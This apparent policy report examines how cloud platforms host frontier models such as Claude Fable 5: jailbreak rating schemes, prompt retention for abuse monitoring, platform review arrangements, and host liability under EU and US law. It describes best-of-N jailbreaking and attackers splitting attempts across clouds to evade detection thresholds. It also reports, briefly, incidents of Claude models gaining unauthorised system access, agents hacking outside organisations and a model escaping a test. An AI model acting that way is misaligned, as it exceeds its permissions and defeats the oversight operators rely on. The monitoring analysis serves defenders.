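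Resilient Cyber shared the concern about who controls the score, and argued that companies will lose credibility if they rate flaws in their own products. It also pointed out that the draft doesn't account for where a model is running. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot matters much less than the same jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems. A platform like AWS is well placed to supply this information because it often knows which of its customers' systems a model can reach.

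By 10 November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had its own proposal for a CVSS-style system for rating jailbreaks. It grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. Those criteria closely match three of the four in Anthropic's draft, so the Forum probably built on it. A shared standard would help platforms and developers agree on how serious a finding is, but the companies that sell the models would still be writing it.

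## Who may read customers' prompts: retention rules for Claude Fable

Anthropic expected some attackers to get past Fable 5's classifiers, and it planned to catch them by keeping customers' prompts for 30 days and looking for patterns in them. But many companies had chosen Bedrock because AWS promised that a model's developer would never see their prompts. Anthropic's plan conflicted with that promise, and AWS and Anthropic have been revising the rules since Fable 5 launched.

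### Why Anthropic wants to keep prompts

A classifier that judges one request at a time can miss an attack spread over many. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of slightly different versions of the same request, hoping one gets past the safeguards. A single failed attempt may look like an odd question, but hundreds in a row are easy to recognise as an attack if somebody has kept them. Stolen accounts pose a similar problem because the thief's requests come from a company with a clean record. The best clue may be a sudden change in how that company uses the model.

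Retention can also help when nobody intended harm. Anthropic reported in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. A company that lets agents work for hours without supervision may need a record to find out what went wrong.

Anthropic applies the retention rule to what it calls Covered Models, which are substantially more capable than earlier Claude models and more dangerous if misused. It has designated six so far: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, their 5.1 versions on 31 August and their 5.2 versions on 9 November. Opus 4.8 and other older models keep their existing terms.

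The rule affected organisations with zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't store prompts or answers. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, using a Mythos-class model voided such an agreement for that traffic, with no way to opt out. Ordinary users of the Claude app saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

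By default, none of Anthropic's staff can read retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission.

The reasoning behind retention is sound, but there is little public evidence of how much retention has helped. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports "substantial evidence of attempted misuse", including cases involving stolen business accounts. It doesn't say how many attacks the company would have missed if it hadn't kept the prompts. Customers would find it easier to accept the rule if they knew that number.

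### Bedrock at launch

| Arrangement on Bedrock | Where the prompts are kept | Who may read them | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch rules, June 2026 | Disputed: outside AWS's boundary, according to AWS; inside AWS, according to Anthropic | Anthropic's approved reviewers | 30 days, or longer if flagged |
| Amazon's review, in place by September 2026 | AWS | Amazon staff | Up to 30 days |
| Temporary exemption for eligible customers, until 31 December 2026 | Nowhere | Nobody | Not kept |
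| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, as planned | The customer's own cloud account | The customer's own staff | Up to 30 days |

To use Fable 5 at launch, Bedrock customers had to switch their account or project to a mode called provider_data_share. AWS warned that their data would then "leave AWS's data and security boundary". This had not happened with any earlier model on Bedrock, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026).

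Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that AWS had given up Bedrock's main attraction, its role as a neutral intermediary between companies and model developers. Customers in regulated industries would have to list Anthropic as another company handling their data, amend their contracts and check that they still had a legal basis for sending it. A German user quoted by InfoQ called the rule "a deal breaker". Another user handled health data, for which American law requires a privacy agreement, and had one with AWS but not with Anthropic.

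AWS introduced the sharing setting at the same time as the model, so security teams had no chance to prepare. A single command could change it for a whole account. Farris complained that AWS's launch post explained how to turn sharing on but not how to block it, and that the change could appear in a different log from the one customers were watching. The setting's effect was limited because it only permitted sharing, and each model had its own rules. AWS says prompts to Opus 4.8 stayed with AWS even in an account that had turned sharing on.

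The two companies also gave customers different accounts of where the data went. AWS said that it left AWS's boundary, while Anthropic said that it "stays in AWS". Farris suggested that both could be true if Anthropic's reviewers read the data on AWS's machines. That may be right, but a bank that has to tell its regulator where its records are can't rely on a researcher's guess.

In theory, this arrangement was the best of the Bedrock versions for catching attackers. Anthropic knows the model's weaknesses better than anyone, and if it received prompts from every cloud, it could compare them. Anthropic would still have missed an attacker who used Fable for one part of an attack and another developer's model for the rest, or who worked so slowly that the early prompts had been deleted.

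A user whom Fable 5 refused could also send the request to the older Opus 4.8, and AWS neither kept that model's answer nor shared it with Anthropic. The gap was modest because Opus 4.8 is less capable, but it meant the record ended just after the user had made a suspicious request.

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after launch, which left little time to see how the review worked. The retention requirement still applied when the model returned in July, according to JetStream Security's *AI Advisory*.

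### Amazon takes over the review

By the time Fable 5.1 reached Bedrock on 1 September, AWS had a new mode called aws_review. In this mode, Amazon staff carry out any human review and Anthropic doesn't receive the prompts, according to AWS. The mode now also covers Fable 5 and Fable 5.2.

This addresses the main objection from customers who didn't want the developer to see their data. But AWS now keeps a copy of their prompts, whereas before, nobody kept copies of prompts sent to Claude through Bedrock. If a customer lets AWS process requests in several regions, AWS stores each copy in the region that handled the request, so a European company needs to check which regions it has allowed.

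AWS's documents leave some doubt about how much its staff may read. AWS limits human review to traffic its classifiers have flagged, but its retention guide says AWS may review Fable data "on any request". AWS probably intends the narrower rule, but a law firm would want that confirmed before pasting a client's papers into the model.

The companies also describe the time limit differently. Anthropic requires retention for at least 30 days, while AWS promises to keep the data for no more than 30 days. The difference may only be loose wording, but slow attacks would be harder to find if AWS deleted the data sooner.

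The old provider_data_share mode still exists. AWS calls it "legacy" and says it doesn't share content with developers "today". Customers who chose it in June can leave it on and keep using Fable. They would be wise to change it anyway, because the mode gives AWS a permission that it might use later.

AWS has one advantage over Anthropic as a reviewer because it knows who pays for each account and can contact them. Its main weakness is that it sees only the traffic on its own cloud. Suppose an attacker splits 600 jailbreak attempts equally among Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's own service. A system that raises an alarm after 300 similar attempts would catch the attacker if one company held all the records, but not if three companies each saw 200. The companies could lower the threshold to 150, but they would then flag more honest customers, such as a company that runs the same test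 on its chatbot hundreds of times.

The platforms and Anthropic could reduce this problem without sharing prompts. If AWS found a new jailbreak, it could send the others a description of the pattern, and they could search their own records for it. This would help most with attacks that someone has already recognised, and less with those that look suspicious only when the companies' records are combined.

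AWS applies a lighter rule to OpenAI's closed models, keeping only flagged traffic. It therefore stores fewer customers' prompts, but if each request in a series looks innocent, none of them is kept for later examination.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Many regulated companies didn't want staff at Amazon or Anthropic reading their prompts. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with AWS, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 customers. The customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems search recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or evidence that someone has stolen the account. They send any warning to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic says none of its employees needs to read the data.

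Banks had a large part in the design. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest American banks, worked on it with Anthropic. Scott DePasquale, the center's president, said they had to settle "who holds the data, who holds the keys" and when a person may look at the data, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Companies often have strict rules about who may see legal advice or drug-safety reports, and their own security teams may already be cleared to see them.

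The Stack reported in August that OpenAI had described technology similar to Anthropic's the day before Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, confirmed Anthropic's plans. Both labs want banks as customers, so neither can easily insist on holding customers' data if the other doesn't.

Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable for internal work with no retention. AWS offers this exemption until 31 December. The live classifiers still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption if someone misuses it.

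The exemption is hard to reconcile with the argument for retention. In June, Anthropic said zero retention was not available for Covered Models on any platform. By September, it was offering zero retention to some of its most important customers, before the replacement monitoring was ready. A large bank is unlikely to plan a cyberattack, but an attacker who takes over its account can use the same model, and there would be no stored record that might expose the change in behaviour.

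If the new system isn't ready by January, these customers will have to accept retention by AWS, go back to an older Claude model or hope for an extension. In its guide to abuse detection, AWS still says the programme "plans to enable" storage in the customer's own account.

When it works as intended, the system should be good at catching stolen accounts, because the warning goes to the victim, who has a strong reason to act. It should also help a company find an employee who is misusing Claude. It is much weaker if the company's managers are responsible for the misuse, because they would receive the warning about themselves. Restricting the programme to eligible customers makes that less likely but can't rule it out.

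A criminal group with stolen accounts at five companies might also leave little evidence at each one. Anthropic wants to connect suspicious activity "across time and accounts", but doesn't explain in its announcement whether the automated systems can compare data from different customers. If they can't, the group has the same advantage as the attacker who divides the work between three clouds.

The design may also make it harder for Anthropic to report malicious use to the US government, as it promised in June to get the export controls lifted. Anthropic can't report misuse that only the customer knows about. It could require customers to tell it about confirmed cases, without sending the prompts, but the announcement doesn't mention this.

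### Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry

Google puts Fable and Mythos in its "Advanced AI" category, along with several OpenAI models. Someone with authority to bind the customer must accept extra terms for each project. Google then logs every prompt and answer and keeps the logs for up to 30 days in the region the customer has chosen, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Customers can't protect these logs with their own encryption keys, although the banks asked for that option.

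It is less clear what Anthropic can see in Google's cloud. Google tells customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that they must turn on data sharing with Anthropic, while Anthropic tells them the retained data stays in Google's cloud. AWS customers faced the same contradiction in June, and Google customers still faced it in November.

In August, Google Cloud named only itself as running the tools that search the logs. By November, it named "Google and Model Providers". Anthropic may therefore have gained a larger role on Google Cloud after losing one on Bedrock. But Google also added OpenAI's models to the rules between those dates, so it may have changed the wording because of OpenAI.

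Google's rules for one of its own models, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), are less intrusive for customers. Google also logs traffic to this model for up to 30 days, but it keeps the logs inside the customer's environment and, by default, exempts companies with a negotiated master agreement from human review. Anthropic plans to offer something similar. Until it does, a bank that wants help with security work has a privacy reason to prefer Google's model to Claude, regardless of which model has better safeguards.

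Foundry is simpler because Anthropic operates Claude there and handles the prompts itself. Microsoft generally offers zero data retention for Claude, but a customer that has it must create a separate Azure subscription to use a Covered Model. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, an administrator has to turn on Fable 5. Microsoft warns that Anthropic then controls how the data is stored and that the data may leave the customer's region. Of the three clouds, Foundry probably gives Anthropic the clearest view of misuse, but Microsoft has little chance to notice anything Anthropic misses.

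### Microsoft's restriction on its own staff

Microsoft began selling Fable 5 to Foundry and GitHub Copilot customers at launch, but it didn't let its employees choose the model in their internal version of GitHub Copilot. *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns* (Warren, 2026) reports that the company's lawyers were still studying the retention rule and were mainly worried about customer data and confidential information. Anthropic could keep prompts for up to two years if it flagged them as violating its usage policy. Employees could still use other Claude models because those came with zero retention.

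Microsoft had good reason to be careful. Its engineers work on unreleased products, some of which compete with Anthropic's, and a coding assistant may read large amounts of source code. The company also holds other businesses' data under contracts that may restrict who else can receive it.

Microsoft's customers have secrets and contracts too, but Microsoft sold them the model before its own lawyers had decided whether Microsoft could safely use it. This wasn't necessarily hypocritical, because each company can judge its own obligations and nobody had to turn Fable on. But it would have helped a small company without a legal department to know that Microsoft's lawyers had doubts, and it had to learn this from the press.

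The public record doesn't show how the restriction ended. Warren reported it on 10 June, and two days later Anthropic suspended the model for everyone, so the question didn't matter until July. Microsoft has not announced whether its lawyers then cleared Fable for staff. The exemption from retention that began in September would remove the lawyers' main objection if Microsoft qualifies.

### How platforms monitored abuse before Fable

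Before Fable, platforms did most of this monitoring themselves and kept much less. Google's standard rules for its ordinary models still work this way. When its classifiers detect suspicious activity, Google may log the customer's prompts for up to 90 days so that authorised staff can investigate. Customers with a master agreement are exempt from this logging by default. Most honest customers therefore never have their prompts stored, but investigators have few earlier prompts to examine when they discover an attack late.

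A Microsoft case shows that a platform can catch serious abuse without handing prompts to the developer. In January 2025 Microsoft announced a lawsuit against a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get into its Azure OpenAI service, generate harmful content and sell access to others. Microsoft had discovered the abuse in July 2024. It cut off the group's access, obtained a court order to seize a website and later named four of the group's alleged developers.

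The case supports Anthropic's concern about stolen accounts, since the group used the accounts of paying customers who had done nothing wrong. It is weaker evidence that the old kind of monitoring would be enough for Fable. Much of the content was abusive imagery, which a reviewer can recognise from a single example. But a request to find a flaw in a server could come from the engineer who maintains it or from an attacker, and the reviewer may need to see what the same account did over the following week to tell which.

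### Confidentiality and oversight

Farris also objected to retention because Anthropic is an American company, so the CLOUD Act, a US law on access to data held by American technology companies, could let the government demand the data it keeps. He doubted that Anthropic could resist pressure from the Pentagon. But the law also applies to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so moving the review from Anthropic to Amazon does little for a German company with this worry. The old arrangement protected such a company mainly because nobody had kept its prompts, so there was nothing to hand over.

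Customers' strongest confidentiality objection is therefore to storage itself. A thief could steal any stored copy or a court could demand it, and restricting who may read it only partly reduces that risk. Storage in the customer's own account is better because the customer already protects similar records there. Many banks must keep their business communications anyway, so one more log under their control may add little risk.

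The case for oversight is strongest for customers the host knows little about. Anyone with a credit card and a plausible company name may be able to open a cloud account, and it would make no sense to send warnings only to the person who opened it. Somebody outside the customer's company needs to be able to look at the records of these accounts. Amazon is a reasonable choice on Bedrock, provided that it has reviewers who understand the model and quickly tells Anthropic about new jailbreaks.

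Anthropic's plan roughly follows this division, with customer-held records for established companies and outside review for everyone else. The plan is hard on small organisations with sensitive data, such as a clinic or a two-person law firm, which may have the same duties of secrecy as a bank but less chance of qualifying for special terms. Until they qualify, they have to let Amazon keep their prompts or use an older model.

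Nobody outside the companies can yet tell how much each version weakens detection. Anthropic and the clouds could find out by hiring testers to run the same simulated attack under each version, first from one account and then split across several accounts and clouds. If Amazon's reviewers caught nearly as many attacks as Anthropic's did, there would be little reason to resume sending customers' prompts to the developer.

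## What the law asks of a host

Microsoft tested Grok 4 before selling it, and Amazon looked for ways around Claude Fable 5's safeguards, but no AI law appears to have required either company to do so. Most AI laws put duties on the company that trained a model or the company that uses it. A platform that only runs the model does neither, and its legal exposure comes mainly from export controls and older rules about negligence and defective products.

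### Roles in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns companies duties based on their role. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) lists six main roles. The table shows the three that matter most for a model in a cloud catalogue, along with the downstream provider, which the Act defines separately. The definitions below paraphrase the European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the legal text.

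| Role | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a model | Develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name | Anthropic, for Claude |
| Downstream provider | Builds an AI system, such as a chatbot, around a model | Microsoft, when it puts Claude in Copilot |
| Distributor | Makes an AI system available in the EU without being its provider or importer | A shop that resells a finished chatbot |
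| Deployer | Uses an AI system in its work | A bank whose staff use Copilot |

A platform that sells an unmodified model doesn't fit any of these roles well. AWS isn't Claude's provider, because it sells the model under Anthropic's name. The closest role is distributor, but its definition covers only finished AI systems, not models on their own.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) support this reading. If a company uploads its model to a repository that another company hosts, the developer is the provider. The guidelines also treat a model's first release through a cloud service as putting it on the market. Anthropic therefore keeps its duties even if a European customer can buy a model only through Bedrock. The guidelines are not binding, and none of their examples covers a host that also runs the model and its classifiers,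 as AWS does.

A regulator could argue that such a host has built a system of its own. The Act defines a general-purpose AI system as one based on a general-purpose model and able to serve many purposes, including as part of other systems. Grok 4.1 Fast with Microsoft's fixed safety prompt and filters arguably fits that description. Microsoft would then be the system's provider and would have to ensure the output carried machine-readable marks, a duty that 高 (2026) describes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Microsoft still wouldn't have to test the model for dangerous capabilities.

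The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, come closer to giving sellers a real duty. Distributors will have to check a system's paperwork and stop selling it if they have reason to think it breaks the rules. But these rules don't cover models on their own, and the EU has postponed them to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

### When a host becomes the provider

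According to the Commission's guidelines, a platform that retrains a model normally becomes the provider of the new version if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 2 × 10²⁵. Microsoft's framework uses the same test, including the same fallback figure for when the original amount of computing is unknown, so Microsoft probably took it from the guidelines.

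Installing filters or writing a system prompt uses no training computation, so neither makes a host the provider. The one-third test is less reliable when a host removes a safeguard. The House chairmen thought a few thousand dollars of computing would strip the refusals from GLM-5.3, far less than a third of its training computation. However, the guidelines call the one-third figure indicative, and the underlying question is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A platform that sold an "uncensored" version of a strong model might therefore still count as the provider, even if the change cost little.

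A company also counts as a model's provider if it builds the model into a product for the EU market when the developer has clearly ruled out use of the model there. A platform that put such a model into its own assistant would take on the developer's duties. The guidelines don't say whether merely listing the model would also make the platform its provider.

The Act excuses developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A licence that requires large users to negotiate separate terms doesn't count as free and open-source, so some of the new Chinese licences would not qualify.

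### European enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's AI Office gained its powers over model providers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test models. It can also order a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says the Office prefers to start with technical talks and can use its formal powers if those fail.

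The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to "get their house in order" and raised the possibility of recalls (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test.

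The AI Office's orders go to providers. If the Office ordered Anthropic to recall a Claude model, the company would have to ask AWS to remove it from Bedrock, as it did with Fable 5 in June. AWS would almost certainly agree. An order to a Chinese developer might achieve less, because the platform runs its own copy of the weights and may have no contract with the developer. Most platforms would probably remove the model anyway, but the Act's rules on general-purpose models don't require them to.

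Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 also have more time to comply, until 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and AWS plans to retire it from Bedrock in March 2027. R1 could therefore leave Bedrock before DeepSeek has to comply.

Since August, downstream providers, including platforms that build products on another company's model, have been able to complain to the AI Office about the developer's documentation, copyright policy or security. This gives them new leverage over the developer. Microsoft could file such a complaint about a model it uses in Copilot. If it only listed the model in Foundry, it would probably have to use the general complaint tool open to everyone.

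After Grok's image scandal, the Commission opened an investigation into X in January 2026 under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The investigation targeted the social network where the pictures appeared, so it put no pressure on the clouds that sold Grok. Since 2 December the AI Act has also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. A cloud that sells a finished image generator could fall under the ban, but it is less clear whether the ban applies to a bare model.

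### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to a "frontier developer", defined as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines "frontier developer" in the same words (New York State Senate, *Section 1420*, 2026). Neither law applies to a company for a model it only hosts, because the company hasn't trained that model.

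Amazon, Microsoft and Google do have duties for any models of their own above the threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise their tests for catastrophic risk when they release a model. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Fines reach $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) adds that a similar Illinois law, SB 315, starts in 2027.

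New York defines deploying a model as making it available to others for use, which is what a platform does. But only the developer must publish a report before deployment. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Doing so today would probably break California law. Microsoft could still sell the model, though it would have good reason to ask xAI about the missing report.

One sentence in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* provides for action against "any person" who operates a large frontier model in New York without the required disclosure statement. Read alone, that sentence might cover AWS, but a court would probably limit it to large frontier developers, because the same section requires the statement only from them.

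Neither law would have made Amazon report its finding about Fable 5. New York's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A jailbreak that researchers find in a test doesn't qualify. A host that sees an incident that does qualify may report it through the channel open to the public, but doesn't have to.

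The RAISE Act also prohibits developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk from their own models. AWS's assurance that Fable 5 had "strong safeguards" falls outside this rule because Fable 5 isn't an AWS model. General consumer protection law still prohibits AWS from deceiving its customers.

The required disclosure statement gives the state only a partial record of the financial ties between platforms and labs. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, but for a publicly traded developer the threshold is 50%. OpenAI would therefore have to name Microsoft while it stays private, but Anthropic, which is now publicly traded, wouldn't have to name Amazon or Google.

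### The executive order of 2 June

A week before Fable 5's launch, President Trump signed an order on advanced AI. It sets up a voluntary framework for the secure release of frontier models, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The order creates no new mandatory regulations, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* by the lobbying firm BGR (2026), so a platform can ignore it without breaking the law.

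The order may still affect how much time a platform has for its own tests. It asks developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving them to other partners, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Those partners often include cloud companies. If a developer shared a model with the government a month before launch and kept its launch date, AWS or Microsoft might receive the model only days before selling it. Letting the platform's safety testers work alongside the government's would avoid this.

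### Export controls on a hosted model

Ten days after the order, the government imposed mandatory restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The directive applied to access, so a foreign engineer in the United States would have received a controlled export just by sending Fable 5 a prompt, whether directly or through a coding tool or agent.

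The government sent the directive to Anthropic, so whether it also bound AWS depends on its exact terms. AWS would still have been unwise to maintain access on the grounds that the directive was addressed to Anthropic, because American export rules prohibit anyone from selling or servicing an item while knowing that a violation is about to occur. AWS knew about the directive once Anthropic asked it to cut off access. The government can impose civil penalties without proving intent, and a deliberate violation can lead to prison.

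Serving only Americans would have been difficult. Suppose a bank has 2,000 employees who share one Bedrock account, and 150 of them are foreign nationals. AWS sees only one customer, so the bank would have to block those 150 people and check that no shared tool still passed on their requests. AWS could require the bank to promise this in writing but would struggle to verify it. Cutting everyone off is much simpler, and a platform would probably do so again.

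Greenberg Traurig advises customers to confirm that no supplier still routes traffic to a suspended model through a managed service or a second platform. This could happen with software that chooses between models automatically.

The same tool would do little about an open-weight model, since American export rules generally exempt technology that has been published.

### Product liability in Europe

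The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes even careful manufacturers pay for harm caused by their defective products. It expressly counts software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. People can claim compensation for death, physical or psychological injury, damaged property and lost personal data.

The directive may apply to a host more easily than the AI Act does. Companies that make defective components can be liable alongside the product's manufacturer, and a component can be a digital service that the product needs to work. A chatbot built on Bedrock can't answer anything unless AWS runs the model. If an injury happened because AWS forgot to install an updated classifier, AWS could be liable as the maker of a defective component. If the fault lay entirely in the weights, a claim against Anthropic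 would fit better.

A platform's European subsidiary might also count as the importer of an American or Chinese model. Importers can be liable when the manufacturer is outside the EU, so that an injured person in Lyon doesn't have to sue in California or Beijing. Courts haven't yet decided how this rule applies to a model that a customer reaches only over the internet.

Victims often can't tell why an AI system failed. The directive helps them by letting courts order a company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court can presume a defect. A platform that keeps prompt logs might therefore have to hand over something damaging, but without them it could find it hard to show that its filters were working.

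The directive is much less useful against the danger that worried officials about Fable 5. Only natural persons can claim, and they can't claim for damage to property used exclusively for work. A hospital that lost its records to hackers who had used Claude couldn't bring a claim, although a patient injured in the attack might try. The Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based liability for AI but abandoned it in 2025, so fault-based claims still depend on each country's law.

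### Negligence and product liability in the United States

American liability law comes mostly from the states and their courts. To win a negligence case, a victim has to show that the company had a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it and caused the harm as a result. A platform clearly has some duties to its customers, but it is much less certain that it has one to a stranger whom a customer harms. The stranger's case is weaker still if the customer's act was a crime.

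Under strict product liability, a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, but must show that the model is a product and that the platform is its seller. Courts have disagreed about whether Amazon is the seller of other companies' goods in its online shop. In 2020 a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a laptop battery that exploded after another company sold it through the site. The following year, the Texas Supreme Court decided that Amazon was not the seller of a third party's remote control. AWS is more involved with a model on Bedrock than the shop is with a battery, because AWS runs the model every time it answers. But many courts hesitate to treat words on a screen as a product.

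A case from Florida suggests that supplying a chatbot's technology can be enough to get a company into court. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her teenage son became attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself. She also sued Google, partly because it had supplied cloud computing to the company. In May 2025 a federal judge let the main claims against both go ahead. Google's links to Character Technologies went well beyond hosting, since former Google employees had founded the company and Garcia alleged that Google's own technology was part of the product. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case ended without a final ruling on a host's legal duties.

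Safety testing can hurt or help a platform in court. Microsoft's warning that Grok 4.3 is "less safe" could help a victim prove that Microsoft knew of the danger. It could also help Microsoft show that it had warned the business that chose the model. A platform that tested nothing would have less to explain in court, although a jury might consider the lack of testing careless. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to avoid testing by giving some legal protection to hosts that test models and publish the results.

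### The dispute over Section 230

Under Section 230, a US law from 1996, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why a victim usually can't sue a social network over a user's post. The protection does not apply if the service is even partly responsible for creating the information.

The defence looks weak for a developer such as Anthropic, which trained Claude to compose new sentences. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting and presenting other people's content. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, have also said it shouldn't cover generative AI.

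A host has a somewhat better argument. AWS could say that the customer supplied the prompt, Anthropic supplied the model and AWS only ran the machines. The counterargument is that nobody had written the harmful answer until AWS's machines produced it. A platform that adds its own system prompt or retrains the model would find it harder to deny that it helped create the answer. The question remains unsettled, so a platform would take a large risk by planning its safety work on the assumption that it would win.

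Section 230 would matter less when an agent acts. If Grok deletes a company's files, the company could base its claim on the deletion, without treating anyone as a publisher.

### What the contracts shift

Platforms' standard contracts put most of the remaining risk on customers. Under its customer agreement, AWS provides its services and other companies' content "as is". The agreement normally caps AWS's liability at the fees the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Customers must also cover AWS's costs if a third party sues over how they or their users used the service. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms.

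The promises made to customers mostly concern copyright. Microsoft promises to defend customers who are sued over the output of certain models, if they used the required filters. AWS does the same for some of its own models, and developers such as Anthropic offer their own copyright protection to business customers. None of these promises would normally cover a patient's injury or a hacked server.

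Anthropic disclaims responsibility for the marketplace platform, and AWS disclaims responsibility for third-party content. A customer with a problem that involves both companies, such as a classifier that Anthropic updated and AWS installed late, may therefore have trouble recovering much from either, and buyers can easily overlook this.

These clauses bind only the companies that agreed to them. They don't stop anyone else from suing, and under the EU directive a company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

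### One wrong answer by three routes

Suppose a Belgian pharmacy chain launches a chatbot in January 2027. A customer asks whether she can take a painkiller with her blood thinner, the chatbot wrongly says yes, and she suffers a serious bleed. Her losses come to €400,000.

| | Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Claude Platform on AWS | Open-weight model on the chain's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy chain | Most exposed | Most exposed | Most exposed, and perhaps the only realistic target |
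| Developer | Liable if the model was defective | Liable if the model or the service was defective | Possibly liable if it released the model commercially |
| Platform | Possibly liable if its service was defective, or as importer | Less likely, because it handles logins and bills | Not involved |

The chain is the obvious target whichever legal route the customer takes, because it built the chatbot and let it answer medical questions. It might argue that the error was only wrong information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. The customer would reply that software for checking medicines is defective if it gets a common combination wrong.

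If the model ran on Bedrock, she would want to know whether the error came from the weights or from something AWS did, such as serving an outdated version. AWS and the chain hold the records that could show this. If Anthropic ran the model itself, it would be responsible for both the weights and the service, so her lawyers would have one fewer company to investigate.

With the open-weight model, the chain would have chosen the version, filters and settings itself. The developer could try to rely on the directive's exemption for free and open-source software, but the exemption covers only software supplied outside a commercial activity. Even if she had a good claim against a company in Beijing, she might struggle to collect. If the chain had rented a bare machine from AWS instead of using its own, AWS would still be an unlikely target, since it wouldn't have chosen or supplied the model.

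Suppose the chain pays her the full €400,000 and then tries to recover the money from AWS, which it paid €60,000 for Bedrock over the previous year. If a court enforces the standard limit, the chain can't recover more than €60,000, even if the mistake was entirely AWS's. A company choosing between hosts should compare their liability limits as well as their prices.

In the United States, the customer would probably sue the chain for negligence and might also sue the developer and the platform. AWS would argue that it owed her no duty, that it hadn't sold a product and that Section 230 protected it. It might well win on one of these points, but perhaps only after expensive litigation.

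### Proposals to regulate through the cloud

Several researchers want governments to give cloud companies a larger role. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies that supply computing power protect models from theft, keep records that governments can use, verify what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. These functions resemble banks' duties to check their customers and report suspicious payments.

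The proposal relies on information that cloud providers mostly have already. A provider knows who pays, how many chips they rent and for how long, so it can estimate the total computing used. It can also often tell whether a customer is training a model or running one from patterns in the chips' activity, without reading any prompts.

The US Commerce Department proposed a narrower version in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule had not taken effect when Trump revoked one of the orders behind it a year later.

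Both ideas were aimed mainly at training. For hosted models, customer identification would help most when someone rents machines to run downloaded weights, because the developer then has no control and the platform may not know which model is running. On Bedrock, AWS already has an account holder it can question and suspend.

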